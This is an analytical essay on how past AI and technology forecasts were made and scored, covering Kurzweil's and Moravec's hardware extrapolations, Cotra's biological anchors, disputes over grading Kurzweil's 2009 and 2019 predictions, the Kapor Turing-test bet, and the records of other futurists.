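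The predicted acceleration depends on c2 staying constant, which means that a given amount of computing always adds the same amount of knowledge. Suppose instead that discoveries get harder as people make more of them, so that the same computing adds half as much once knowledge has doubled. The second equation becomes dW/dt = c2 × V ÷ W, which equals c1 × c2, a constant, so knowledge grows steadily without accelerating. The model doesn't show which assumption is right, so the case for acceleration depends on the historical data.

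Kurzweil's data were the speeds of 49 calculators and computers per $1,000, from the whole of the twentieth century. He fitted this curve to them:

calculations a second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900) ÷ 100) − 11)

For 2000 the formula gives about 2.5 × 10^9. It reaches 2 × 10^16 late in 2023, which agrees with his published date. Its predictions for the next century come from the curve's upward bend. If computing had kept up its average pace for the twentieth century, doubling about every 25 months, the target date would be 2048. If it had kept the pace that the curve shows for 2000, doubling every 14 or 15 months, the date would be 2028. If the pace keeps rising, as the formula assumes, the date is about 2024. So over this period the acceleration in Kurzweil's law brings the date forward by only about four years. Most of his early date comes from assuming that the unusually fast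 pace of the 1990s would last.

In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil also assumed that from 2000 onwards most of the work would consist of the simple calculations that neural networks use, and that these would be at least 100 times cheaper than ordinary ones. He estimated that this brought the date forward by about six years, so without it 2023 becomes about 2029.

Dan Luu, a software engineer who reviewed the methods of well-known futurists, thinks Kurzweil forced his data into the shape he wanted. Luu says Kurzweil took points from the silicon era, added a very old one from before it, fitted a curve that had to shoot upwards, and "rounded up" the result to an exponential. Luu also objects that Kurzweil looked at the shape of the curve and ignored how chips worked. Chip companies were racing to beat an industry roadmap, which briefly made progress look faster than exponential, but engineers expected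 smaller transistors to soon stop bringing the usual gains in speed. Luu says this was so widely known that lecturers taught it to undergraduates.

Luu's account of the fitting doesn't match the 2001 essay, where Kurzweil plots 49 machines, many of them older than silicon chips. Kurzweil could also reply that he himself predicted transistors would stop shrinking by 2019 at the latest, and expected something else to replace them. But this answers only part of the objection. An engineer who knew that speed gains were about to fade had a reason to expect a slowdown soon after 2005, and Kurzweil's formula can't account for that knowledge because its three constants describe past growth. His claim that a new method always arrives in time rests on four earlier changes of method, which is little evidence for a law.

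The charge of rounding up is stronger for Kurzweil's claims about life expectancy. In 2001 he wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would rise by more than a year every year. Luu puts the actual annual gain at about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) reports that Kurzweil has traced his interest in future technology to the early death of his father, whom he hopes to bring back. This is a reason to check his calculations with extra care, though it doesn't affect whether they are right.

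### How 2029 and 2045 follow

Deriving Kurzweil's best-known dates takes further steps. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* he expected a $1,000 computer to match the brain's capacity in 2019 and AI to reach human level in 2029. In 2005 he explained the gap by saying that the hardware would be ready by about 2020 and the software would take roughly a decade longer. He gave reasons for optimism about software, mostly progress in scanning the brain, but no measured quantity that doubles until it reaches a target, so the decade is a judgement. If the software took three decades longer instead, human-level AI would arrive in about 2050, even if his hardware forecasts were all correct.

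Kurzweil's date of 2045 for the singularity also comes from hardware projections. He expected $1,000 to buy 10^26 calculations a second by the mid-2040s, which by his estimate matches ten billion human brains. He also expected the world to spend at least a trillion dollars a year on computing, enough for a billion such machines. The computing power added in one year would then be a billion times that of all human brains. He considered that change profound enough to call it the singularity.

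However, the appendix to the same book projects that $1,000 of computing will reach 10^26 in about 2049, four years too late for the main text's date of 2045. The choice of threshold is also subjective. On the same curve, a threshold of a million times human capacity would give a date about seven years earlier, and a trillion times would give one about seven years later. Kurzweil was open about choosing the threshold, but people who quote 2045 usually don't mention it.

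### What the hardware costs now

The hardware forecasts are old enough to compare with actual prices. In January 2025 Nvidia released the RTX 5090 graphics card at a list price of $1,999, roughly $1,000 in 1998 money, although many buyers paid more. The card does about 10^14 calculations a second in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. That matches Moravec's figure for the brain, five years before his deadline. Starting from his 500 MIPS in 1998, that is an average of one doubling every 18 months.

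The comparison makes Moravec's forecast look a little better than it was. A graphics card needs a computer around it, and it reaches that speed only by doing the same operation on many numbers at once. Moravec was counting general-purpose instructions, and an ordinary desktop processor still runs only a few hundred billion of those a second. But graphics cards are very well suited to vision and neural networks, so it seems fair to call his hardware forecast about right.

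Kurzweil's hardware forecasts did worse. Two years after the date he gave in 2001, the same card is 200 times short of his target of 2 × 10^16 in 32-bit arithmetic. He had allowed for neural networks using simpler, less precise calculations, and they do. Nvidia's most favourable figure for the card, in very imprecise 4-bit arithmetic, is about 3.4 × 10^15, a sixth of the target and less than three doublings away. On this most generous reading, his 2001 forecast was a few years too early. His other date, 2012, was much further off, since $1,000 of graphics cards that year delivered about 6 × 10^12, more than 3,000 times too little.

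### From hardware to intelligence

In 2001 Kurzweil himself called hardware with the brain's capacity "necessary but not sufficient" for human-level AI. Moravec recalls that his adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, thought the computers of the 1970s were already powerful enough and that the field lacked ideas. McCarthy jokingly put the shortfall at two Newtons and three Einsteins. If he was right, nobody could use the price of computing to predict when AI would arrive.

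In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (1998), Moravec argues from the history of AI that computing power sets the pace at which intelligent machines arrive. The computers available to AI programs stayed at about 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990, because a growing number of researchers, each with less to spend, bought cheaper machines. The field made little progress in that time. After 1990 the power available to each program doubled yearly, and machines began to read print, recognise speech and steer vehicles along roads. This history is good evidence that too little hardware can hold AI back, but weaker evidence that enough hardware will promptly produce human-level AI. Moravec didn't really claim that it would. He expected the hardware before 2030, but in *Rise of the Robots* he predicted that robot brains would begin to rival human intelligence only by 2050.

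Paul Allen, who co-founded Microsoft, made the software objection to Kurzweil in a 2011 article with the computer scientist Mark Greaves. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* lays out the argument in steps. Human-level AI needs software as well as hardware. To get the software, people must understand the brain in detail, find a way to duplicate brains, or build something equivalent from scratch. Detailed understanding by 2045 would require science to accelerate enormously, because researchers still understand very little of the brain. Allen and Greaves did not expect that acceleration. They described a "complexity brake", in which progress slows because each further step in understanding a natural system requires more specialised knowledge. In Kurzweil's model, they were claiming that c2 falls.

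In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen cited only the 2001 essay and seemed not to have read the book he was criticising. He answered the complexity brake by arguing that the brain is simpler than it looks. The human genome holds the instructions for growing a brain and would compress to about 50 million bytes, so most of the brain's complexity must come from repeating patterns. Moravec had made a similar point in 1998. Kurzweil also denied that software improves slowly. He cited one kind of planning problem that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988, with a factor of about 1,000 coming from faster processors and a factor of about 43,000 from better methods.

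The genome argument shows less than Kurzweil wanted, since a design that takes little information to specify can still be very hard to work out from the finished brain. The planning example shows that software can improve quickly, but it comes from a field where the problem was already well defined.

Kurzweil and Allen both mostly expected the wrong route to AI. The AI systems that now write software and prove theorems came from training very large neural networks on text and other data, and their builders needed neither a detailed theory of the brain nor a scan of one. Allen's argument therefore failed on building AI from scratch, the option he spent least effort on. Kurzweil mentioned large neural networks that would learn by reading, and expected computers to read and understand documents in the 2010s. But he called copying the brain's design the "most compelling" way to get the software,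 and expected tiny robots in the bloodstream to help scan the brain by 2030. He was closer than Allen about what machines would do, but his reasons were partly wrong.

Training also undermines the $1,000 target. Moravec foresaw in 1998 that big computers "at the factory" would do the learning and that manufacturers would copy the results into cheap machines, but he based his date on the price of the cheap machine. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, took about 10^23 calculations to train. At the 10^14 calculations a second that Moravec estimated for the brain, that would take about 32 years. Companies have spent far more on one training run than the twenty million dollars he thought nobody would spend on an artificial person, because they can sell copies of the result.

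### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, based a later version of the method on the amount of computing needed to train an AI system. Her 2020 report on "biological anchors" forecast the arrival of "transformative AI", meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, Cotra basically calculated the date from estimates of how many calculations it would take to train such a system and how quickly the AI industry was gaining access to computing.

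Cotra used several anchors rather than one number for the brain. One was the computing a human brain does between birth and adulthood, about 10^24 calculations. Another was all the computing animals' nervous systems did during evolution, about 10^41. These are 56 doublings apart, or about 85 years at 18 months per doubling. She weighted the anchors and combined them with ranges for future spending, computing prices and improvements in algorithms. According to Alexander's earlier review, *Biological Anchors*, the result was a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

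Cotra's forecast improves on Moravec's and Kurzweil's because readers can see how unsure she was. But her probabilities are only as reliable as the weights behind them, and there is no experiment to determine how much weight to give evolution.

Yudkowsky rejected the approach altogether in 2021. His main objection was that evolution and AI researchers use computing in such different ways that the amount one needs is almost no guide to the amount the other needs. He pointed out that a brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast that AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. He also thought the method had a bad record and would never stop producing comfortable dates. In the dialogue, as *Bio Anchors* retells it, he predicts that someone will publish another biological estimate two years before the end of the world, and that it will put AI 30 years away.

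In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy argued that Yudkowsky had mistaken an attempt to bound the date for an attempt to pinpoint it. Cotra's report did not need to assume that present methods would lead to transformative AI. If brute-force training would eventually work, its cost puts a rough limit on how long the wait can be, and a clever discovery could only shorten it. This is a good defence of the method, but most readers took 2052 as a central estimate, and a date for the slow route is a poor central estimate if faster routes are likely. Karnofsky has also allowed that some tasks may be too hard to learn by trial and error at any affordable cost, in which case the limit fails as well.

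Events since then have favoured earlier dates. In 2022 Cotra moved her central estimate to 2040, according to a reading of Alexander's essay on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2026), and Alexander now considers a date in the 2050s implausible. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* he goes through her inputs to find the mistake. She was close on how much companies would spend and on how much computing a dollar would buy, but she ignored that companies would run their training for longer. Her big error was expecting algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year. The actual figure was about 200%, which tripled what the same hardware could do each year.

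The date the formula gives depends heavily on how fast algorithms are assumed to improve. In Alexander's figures, the computing used for training grows 3.6 times a year. A target of ten billion times the present level would then be about 15 years away if algorithms improve by 30% a year, and under 10 if their efficiency triples each year.

A single wrong input may not be the whole explanation. In *Mis-estimating one parameter can ruin the whole project*, a comment thread on Alexander's blog, one reader points out that Cotra's own update made about five changes that shortened her timeline, and that none of them simply raised the rate of algorithmic progress. David Schneider-Joseph raised a more basic problem, which Alexander passed on in *Open Thread 422*. Cotra had to estimate how much less efficient AI was than the brain in 2020, and settled on a factor of about 300, give or take a factor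 of ten. Hardly any of her evidence concerned AI. She relied partly on how dialysis machines compare with kidneys and solar panels with leaves, and those comparisons would have given much the same answer in 2000 or in 2040, although AI algorithms changed enormously in between.

Yudkowsky was right that Cotra's central date was too late, but he offered few numbers apart from a half-serious bet at even odds on 2030, so his record is hard to compare with hers. Forecasters haven't abandoned her method. According to *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors*, Daniel Kokotajlo, AI 2027's lead author, has praised her model. Because Cotra wrote down each input separately, her critics could identify six years later which ones were wrong, and nobody can do that with the decade Kurzweil allowed for software.

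## Scoring a futurist's predictions: Kurzweil's record

Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) has a chapter on life in 2009 and another on life in 2019. Kurzweil gave himself 86% for the 2009 chapter. Luu, working from a list of predictions for both years, gave him 7%. They disagree mostly about how to grade the predictions, and only slightly about what happened.

### Why old forecasts are hard to grade

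In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) tried to find out how accurate forecasts made at least ten years ahead tend to be. He looked for studies that had graded many such forecasts, and commissioned a new one, but found it difficult to learn much from any of these studies.

The first obstacle Muehlhauser describes is vague wording. A 1964 forecast was that by 2000 automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". He asks whether a machine that did well only on IQ tests would count, or one that could beat people at chess. Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov by 2000, so a generous grader could reasonably call the forecast true and a strict one could reasonably call it false. A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is easier to grade. The level was about 370 in 2000 and reached 380 around 2005, so the forecast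 was wrong by about 10 parts per million.

Even a clear forecast is hard to check if nobody collected the relevant data. Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 people would create most text by dictating it to a computer. One person grading his predictions looked for data on how much text people dictated, found none, and had to rely on personal experience, having never seen anyone do it.

Forecasters also seldom say how confident they are. Kurzweil wrote his chapters in the present tense, as if reporting from 2009 and 2019. This makes every claim sound equally certain, so nobody can measure how well his confidence matched his accuracy.

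Baselines and incentives for accuracy are usually missing too. In many of the exercises Muehlhauser examined, the organisers seem to have had no plan to check the forecasts, so forecasters had little reason to try to get them right. A popular futurist may even have a reason to favour early dates over accurate ones, since an early date for an exciting machine probably sells more books and lectures than a late one.

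### Kurzweil's own grades

Early in 2010 the blogger Michael Anissimov listed seven of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 that looked wrong. Kurzweil replied that it was unfair to pick out seven when he had made 108. According to *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (IEEE Spectrum, 2010), by the science journalist John Rennie, Kurzweil counted 102 of the 108, or 94%, as correct: 89 "entirely" and 13 "essentially", meaning that they would come true within a few years. He rated three others partly correct, two about ten years off, and one wrong, though he said that one was tongue in cheek anyway.

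That October he published a full analysis, *How My Predictions Are Faring* (Kurzweil, 2010), in which he now counted 147 predictions for 2009 in the same book. He graded 115 as correct, 12 as essentially correct, 17 as partly correct and three as wrong. The first two groups total 127, or 86%. Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with him, has called this accuracy "stunning", and many others have repeated the figure.

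The facts about 2009 had not changed between the two counts, but Kurzweil had divided the text into more predictions, and the number he called partly correct had risen from three to 17. Some of the predictions are very small. He took three from one passage about telephones: that a personal computer would also serve as a phone, that phone calls would be mainly wireless, and that they would routinely include moving images. He marked all three correct. It is much easier to be right about what won't exist, and he also gave himself a point for predicting that virtual reality would not yet have a satisfactory sense of touch.

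Many of his readings are generous. He had predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen computers on and around their bodies. He graded this essentially correct after counting the printer on the desk, and expected to pass a dozen soon because each processor core would count as another computer. He marked "three-dimensional chips are commonly used" as true, though he also cited analysts who expected one main type of them to make up 6% of the chip market by 2015. He accepted "continuous economic expansion" for the decade to 2009, although his own table shows the American economy shrinking that year. (The original sentence did allow for "occasional corrections".)

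Kurzweil was also inconsistent about how literally his predictions should be read. When critics objected that hardly anyone wore glasses with a built-in display, he replied that he hadn't predicted such glasses would be common. When they objected that hardly anyone wore a personal computer as jewellery, he asked them to read "personal computer" loosely enough to include a music player clipped to a blouse. Rennie found it hard to reconcile these "lawyerly defenses" with Kurzweil's complaint that his critics were too literal.

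Rennie also found that Kurzweil used a character to present a bold prediction without committing to it. In the 1999 book, Kurzweil suggests in his own voice that a new class of drugs will help to reduce cancer. His imaginary reader Molly then tells him from the future that the drugs have eliminated most forms of cancer as a major killer, and he answers that he hadn't been willing to predict that. He therefore can't claim her version as his own prediction.

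Kurzweil makes two good points in his defence. He complains that critics pick out his failures, and mentions one who listed eight of his 147 predictions, five false and three accurate. Grading the whole list, as Kurzweil did, is the right way to avoid this. He also says that he made his predictions by decade, so one that comes true in 2011 is close enough.

His own reason for forecasting weakens the second point. He explains in the same essay that he began studying trends because most inventions fail through bad timing. An inventor who relied on his books and planned a translating telephone for 2005 would have been ruined long before the first popular translation apps appeared in late 2009. Kurzweil graded that technology under two headings, once as "correct" and once as "essentially correct", and cited the same iPhone app both times.

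### What other graders found

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, started with a small test. He counted 63 paragraphs of predictions in the 2009 chapter and drew ten at random. He judged five to be more or less true and four more or less false, and couldn't classify the last. If 86% of the paragraphs had been correct, a random ten would include five or fewer correct ones less than once in a hundred times. Counting the unclassified paragraph as correct raises the chance only to about one in 25.

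Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, then divided the whole text into 172 predictions and had volunteers rate each as true, weakly true, impossible to decide, weakly false or false. Of the ratings from his nine direct volunteers, 42% were true or weakly true and 46% were false or weakly false. A second group, from Youtopia, a website where people collected points for good deeds, was harsher, at 30% and 57%. Excluding undecided ratings, about 48% of the first group's ratings and 34% of the second's were true or weakly true.

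Armstrong called Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster "with very poor self-assessment" and said that even 30% accuracy was much better than chance. When readers asked how he knew what chance would give, they learned that it was a subjective impression. One reader recalled reading the book in high school when it came out and marking which predictions seemed right. A few dozen copies marked this way at the time would supply the missing baseline and be more useful than another panel of graders.

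In *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020), Armstrong repeated the exercise for the later chapter. He gave 34 assessors 105 statements in random order and told them to judge the world as it was in 2019, before the pandemic, and to ignore how bold or trivial a statement was. Of their 3,078 ratings, 12% were true, 12% weakly true and 52% false, with most of the rest weakly false. The hit rate comes to about 26%, roughly half of what his direct volunteers had found for 2009. A lower score is unsurprising because Kurzweil had looked twice as far ahead.

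The assessors often disagreed. Armstrong measured this with the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance of a rating from the average. On his five-point scale it is 0 if everybody agrees, and 2 if half say "true" and half say "false". It averaged 0.97 over all 105 statements. It was highest, at 1.7, for the claim that computers are so widespread that it is rarely a problem for a student not to have one. Whether that is true depends on what "rarely" means and which students are considered. Nearly half the assessors couldn't decide whether it was now "fully recognized" that the brain has many specialised regions. A reader pointed out that anatomists had recognised this long before 1999, so it is unclear what Kurzweil was predicting. The assessors all agreed on only five statements, which they rated false, and several of these were about virtual reality.

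Luu graded much more strictly. Diamandis had supported the 86% figure with a link to Wikipedia's list of Kurzweil's predictions, so Luu graded that list, taking each item exactly as written. Of the 59 items Luu could judge, four were right, or 7%. With a looser choice of items, seven of 62 were right, or 11%. The correct predictions tended to be safe ones, such as that the world would avoid a general economic collapse and that many deaf people would have cochlear implants.

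| Graders | Predictions for | Number | Share right | What counted as right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, early 2010 | 2009 | 108 | 94% | entirely or essentially correct |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 2009 | 147 | 86% | correct or essentially correct |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | true or weakly true |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 30% | true or weakly true |
| Armstrong's 34 assessors | 2019 | 105 | 24% | true or weakly true |
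| Luu | mostly 2009 and 2019 | 59 | 7% | correct exactly as written |

The shares in the four middle rows are slightly lower than hit rates would be because their totals include undecided or partly correct items.

Luu also objected to how people read Armstrong's 2020 figures. Although 12% of the ratings were "true", that doesn't mean 12% of the predictions came true, because the assessors might have disagreed about every prediction. Luu averaged the ratings for each prediction and found that only three of the 105 averages, or about 3%, rounded to "true".

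Luu is right about the distinction, but the 3% is misleading too. By the same method, only 32 predictions, or 30%, round to "false", although more than half of all ratings were "false". A few dissenters can pull an average away from either end of the scale, so averaging pushes most predictions into the middle. Luu's other complaint, that assessors skipped questions, matters little for the 2020 study. Of the 34 assessors, 24 rated everything, and Armstrong got the same figures after removing the four who had not gone through the predictions in order. The complaint matters more for the 2013 study, which had only about three ratings per prediction.

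Both of Armstrong's studies relied heavily on readers of LessWrong, a forum where many people have strong opinions about Kurzweil's ideas. One reader suggested a better design, in which graders don't know whose predictions they are grading and half of them see each statement reversed, for example "wireless keyboards are not common". If 60% of one group agree that wireless keyboards are common and 60% of the other agree that they aren't, the graders are partly agreeing with whatever they read. Another safeguard is to pay people for finding grading errors, as Arb Research later did when it graded science fiction writers.

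### Three predictions and four graders

Armstrong published his verdicts on a random sample of ten predictions, and one reader graded the same ten without looking at his verdicts. Kurzweil and Luu graded most of the same subjects, so four graders' verdicts can be compared on individual predictions.

| Prediction | Kurzweil | Armstrong | Armstrong's reader | Luu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cables are disappearing | correct | weakly true | false | wrong |
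| People create most text by dictation | partly correct | false | false | wrong |
| Walking machines for people with paralysed legs | correct | true, but late | true enough | wrong |

Nobody disputes that by 2010 wireless equipment had become more common but most desks were still full of wires. Kurzweil defended his prediction that cables would be "disappearing" by pointing out that the word doesn't mean "gone". Armstrong looked at his own desk and gave the prediction partial credit. The reader judged it wrong, because Kurzweil had also listed the devices that would connect without wires, and wired mice, printers and displays still outnumbered wireless ones. Whether the prediction is a hit depends on whether the scoring rule gives credit for the right direction or requires every part to be true.

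Kurzweil's score depends heavily on how partly correct predictions are counted. Armstrong found five of the ten predictions more or less true, but a reader put the score at 10% to 20%. The reader explained that Armstrong had accepted a prediction if most of it was right, while the reader wanted every part to be basically right. The reader added that grading each sentence separately would have given Kurzweil a higher score.

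Kurzweil rated his dictation prediction "partly correct" because a dictation app had become popular in December 2009, though he admitted that people did not yet dictate most of their text. The rating is less generous than it looks, because it didn't raise his 86%, which leaves out partly correct predictions. But it helped keep the number he called wrong down to three, even though a claim about "the majority of text" is false if people type most of it.

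The prediction about walking machines shows how lateness affects scoring. Kurzweil's evidence included a wheelchair that climbs stairs, which is not a walking machine, and a powered leg frame that a company unveiled in October 2010. Armstrong thought the timing was wrong, but he had decided in advance to accept anything that happened by the end of 2011. Another reader objected that when everyone expects a technology to arrive and the forecast covers only ten years, only good timing is impressive.

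Luu graded a different sentence. The 1999 book says that such devices "have been introduced" but that not every paralysed person can use them yet. The item on the Wikipedia list, taken from Kurzweil's predictions for the early 2000s, says that robotic legs allow paraplegics to walk. Luu answered that there may have been a prototype, but that hardly anyone was using them even in 2022. The two verdicts can both be right, because a few machines on sale would satisfy the book's sentence but not the list's. Luu's 7% and Kurzweil's 86% come from different lists as well as different graders.

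The score also depends on how a grader divides the text. Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long journeys, and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of Armstrong's volunteers marked the first statement false and the second true, so Kurzweil got one out of two for a passage whose only interesting claim was wrong. Another reader argued that a prediction of the form "A, though B" should be worth more than either half alone, because it is harder to get right.

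None of these rules is right for every purpose. Armstrong's grades suit a reader who wants to know which technologies to watch, and Luu's suit one who has to rely on the predicted dates.

### The 2019 predictions in late 2026

Some of Kurzweil's admirers noticed that his predictions for 2009 fitted 2019 quite well. Most of his predictions for 2019 should then be true by 2029 if he is always about ten years early, or by 2039 if everything takes twice as long as he expects. One LessWrong reader gave the first idea a 15% chance and the second 25%. Armstrong expected a mixture of right, early and wrong predictions, with no such pattern.

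Seven years later, Kurzweil's record seems mixed. Several predictions that failed in 2019 have since come true, or nearly. He expected people to deal with computers mainly through two-way conversation. In 2019 a voice assistant could set a timer but soon lost track of a discussion. People can now talk to one for an hour about almost anything, but they still use keyboards, which he predicted they would give up. He expected people to begin forming deep relationships with automated personalities, and AI companions now have many devoted users. He also expected computers to make their own art and music. Luu judged this false for 2019, but computers now make both.

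Kurzweil's prediction about the Turing test has held up best. In this test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He wrote that by 2019 there would be widespread reports of computers passing it, but in versions that well-informed observers would not accept. The prediction was too early, but it fairly describes the last two years.

Other predictions are no closer to being fulfilled. Kurzweil expected most computing in 2019 to run on three-dimensional lattices of carbon nanotubes, but chips are still made of silicon. He expected special booths to provide virtual reality with a completely convincing sense of touch over the whole body. Today's headsets reproduce sight and sound well but hardly reproduce touch at all. He also expected life expectancy to exceed 100 by 2019. In the United States it was about 79 in 2024, a little over two years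 more than when he wrote.

A reader of *Assessing Kurzweil* noted in 2020 that Kurzweil overestimated how much hardware and biology would change but did much better on software. The reader added that nobody extrapolating from the translation and speech programs of 1999 would have expected what arrived in the late 2010s. Kurzweil's success on software counts in his favour, but his weaker record on hardware is slightly awkward for him because his law of accelerating returns is based on measurements of hardware.

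Regrading old predictions also makes a forecaster look more accurate than he was. Most of Kurzweil's predictions stay true once they come true, so his score can hardly go down, and anybody who predicts enough inventions will look better in every later decade. A late success is therefore stronger evidence that the invention was possible than that Kurzweil can predict when an invention will arrive.

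A prediction can also come true for a reason unrelated to the forecast. Kurzweil said that by 2019 most meetings, and most dealings between teachers and students, would happen at a distance. This was false in 2019 but became true in much of the world in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic. The equipment had been good enough for years, but people had preferred to meet in person, and many went back to doing so when they could.

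### The 2029 prediction and the Kapor bet

Kurzweil's best-known date, 2029 for human-level AI, has not arrived, but he has tied the prediction to a test that somebody can run. In *Bet 1*, Kapor and Kurzweil (2002) staked $20,000 on whether a computer will have passed the Turing test by 2029. Mitchell Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus, says that none will. If he is right, the money goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and if not, to Kurzweil's own foundation.

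The bet avoids most of the obstacles Muehlhauser describes. The two men agreed on a deadline, a procedure and a penalty for being wrong. Accepting even odds also indicated their confidence, since each man presumably thought he was more likely than not to win.

Kurzweil and Kapor made their test hard. *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, a question on a prediction market, quotes the rules. Three judges each interview four candidates (one computer and three people) by typed messages. The judges must not know the three people personally or by reputation. Each interview lasts two hours, for a total of 24 hours. Two hours gives a judge time to return to an earlier answer, teach the candidate something new and check whether the candidate remembers it.

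Easier versions of the Turing test have led to a series of announcements that a program had passed. In 2014 a program called Eugene Goostman, which posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, persuaded a third of the judges at a London event that it was human after five minutes of chat. Its supposed age and non-native English excused many of its odd replies. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), Kurzweil tried the program himself and was unimpressed. He did not claim the money, and said he expected a long period of doubtful claims before a real pass.

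Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, reported a much better result in 2025. Their judges chatted with a person and a program at the same time for five minutes, then said which was the person. A trader on another market question, *AGI When?*, reported that the judges chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was instructed to act like one. A program indistinguishable from a person would score 50%, so the judges found GPT-4.5 more convincing than the actual people. ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, scored 23% in the same experiment, which suggests that the judges weren't just guessing.

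The experiment doesn't settle the bet, because the rules require conversations 24 times as long. It also doesn't settle what passing would mean. According to *Has AI Succeeded?* (Rapaport, 2026), some people believe that language models have passed and therefore show signs of intelligence, others that they have passed without being intelligent, and others that they haven't passed.

Forecasters expect Kurzweil to win his bet with Kapor. In *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, Barnett (2020) asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus, and 525 of them together put the chance at 85%. Some of the remaining doubt may be about whether anyone will recruit the judges and hold the test. Kurzweil can win as soon as a machine passes, but Kapor has to wait for the deadline.

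Kurzweil has already prepared an argument in case he loses the bet. In a film he made about his ideas, a computer character fails the test in 2029 and passes in 2033. Kurzweil says that Kapor would then win the money, but that his own vision would be "essentially correct", because his critics had said he was wrong by decades or centuries. This argument is much better for the 2029 forecast than for the 2009 predictions, because being four years late is an error of about 13% on a forecast made 30 years ahead but 40% on one made ten years ahead. In consumer electronics, four years is also long enough for a product to be launched and discontinued.

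Winning the bet wouldn't show that human-level AI had arrived. The judges will test whether a machine can pass for a person in typed conversation, and many people who can hold such a conversation couldn't do most jobs. A very capable machine might also fail the test by showing more knowledge than a person would have.

### Other futurists

Other well-known futurists did not do much better than Kurzweil's 7%. Luu started from Wikipedia's list of them, to avoid choosing whom to grade, and found nobody on it with a good record.

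The physicist Michio Kaku interviewed over 150 scientists for *Visions* (1997) and expected this to make his predictions more reliable than those of writers who worked alone. Luu graded the book from the beginning to somewhere in the middle and gave it a score of 3%. Luu left out many statements that something "may" happen, since those are true whatever happens. Kaku called some of Kurzweil's predictions "preposterous", but he expected the microprocessor to be obsolete by 2020.

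Patrick Dixon, a British business speaker, did best of those whom Luu could score, with 10% for *Futurewise* (1998). He correctly saw that telephone lines were getting cheaper and concluded that homes would have a great many of them by 2005, but people bought mobile phones instead. His prediction was wrong because he hadn't considered what people would use so many lines for.

Luu did not score several others. John Naisbitt's *Megatrends* was too vague to grade, though Luu thought its general picture fairly good. Toffler was also mostly too vague, and Luu says he tended to pick out trends just before they stopped. One of his clearer predictions was that people would colonise the ocean long before 2000. Gerard O'Neill, a physicist who promoted space settlement, wrote mostly about 2081, but every prediction that Luu could already check was wrong, including one that there would be many space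 colonies by about 2010.

Luu then looked for people who had done better. Steve Yegge, a programmer, made nine predictions about computing in 2004, and Luu gave him credit for four and a half, or 50%. Bryan Caplan, an economist, reported winning all 23 of his settled public bets. Memos by Bill Gates and other Microsoft executives in the 1990s gave no dates but described in impressive detail how important the web would become. Luu concluded that good forecasters know their subject deeply and study their mistakes, while bad ones apply one big idea, such as exponential growth, to everything.

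Luu admits to picking the successful forecasters from memory, which weakens this comparison. People remember a programmer whose predictions came true and forget the many others who were just as well informed but wrong. Luu replies that Yegge's predictions continued to be accurate after Luu first noticed him. That reduces this concern in Yegge's case, but it doesn't show how many other well-informed programmers failed.

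The tasks were also different. Yegge mostly looked five to ten years ahead in his own field. Caplan bets against other people's rash predictions, once at odds of a hundred to one, so he wins by predicting that little will change. Kurzweil tried to describe the whole world 20 years later. He would surely have scored higher if he had only predicted the state of speech recognition in 2004, and nobody could have used Caplan's method to predict machines that hold a conversation.

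The futurists' low scores are more reliable, because Luu took their names from someone else's list. But a single strict grader assigned the scores, and some are based on only half a book. They are still good evidence that a famous futurist's predictions for specific dates, read literally, usually fail. The evidence that deep knowledge makes predictions more accurate is much weaker, and Luu gives a counterexample. Steve Ballmer, who ran Microsoft in 2007 and had access to information as good as Gates's had been, said there was "no chance" that the iPhone would gain a significant share of the market.

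## Scoring science fiction writers: Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

Asimov, Clarke and the American novelist Robert Heinlein wrote essays about the future as well as stories set in it. In 2022, a research team graded the predictions in their nonfiction and found that Asimov and Clarke were right a little less than half the time, and Heinlein about a third of the time. Luu scored well-known futurists as right only 3% to 10% of the time, so the novelists seem to have done much better, though their graders were more lenient. Nobody has graded their fiction in the same way.

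### How the study worked

The study began when the economist Tyler Cowen asked how well past thinkers had predicted the future, and warned against picking only those who became famous for being right. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky says he responded by looking for people who had predicted things similar to advances in AI, had given the matter some thought, and were famous for some other reason. He vaguely remembered that science fiction had a "Big Three", googled the phrase and took the names that came up.

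He then commissioned Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin of Arb Research, a small consultancy. In about eight weeks they collected 475 files of books, essays and interviews, covering about a third of the three men's nonfiction. They searched the files for wording typical of predictions, read the results, and hired contractors to help with the grading. They took no predictions from stories or novels, so the study tests how well the writers predicted when speaking for themselves, and doesn't show whether fiction such as *I, Robot* is a reliable guide.

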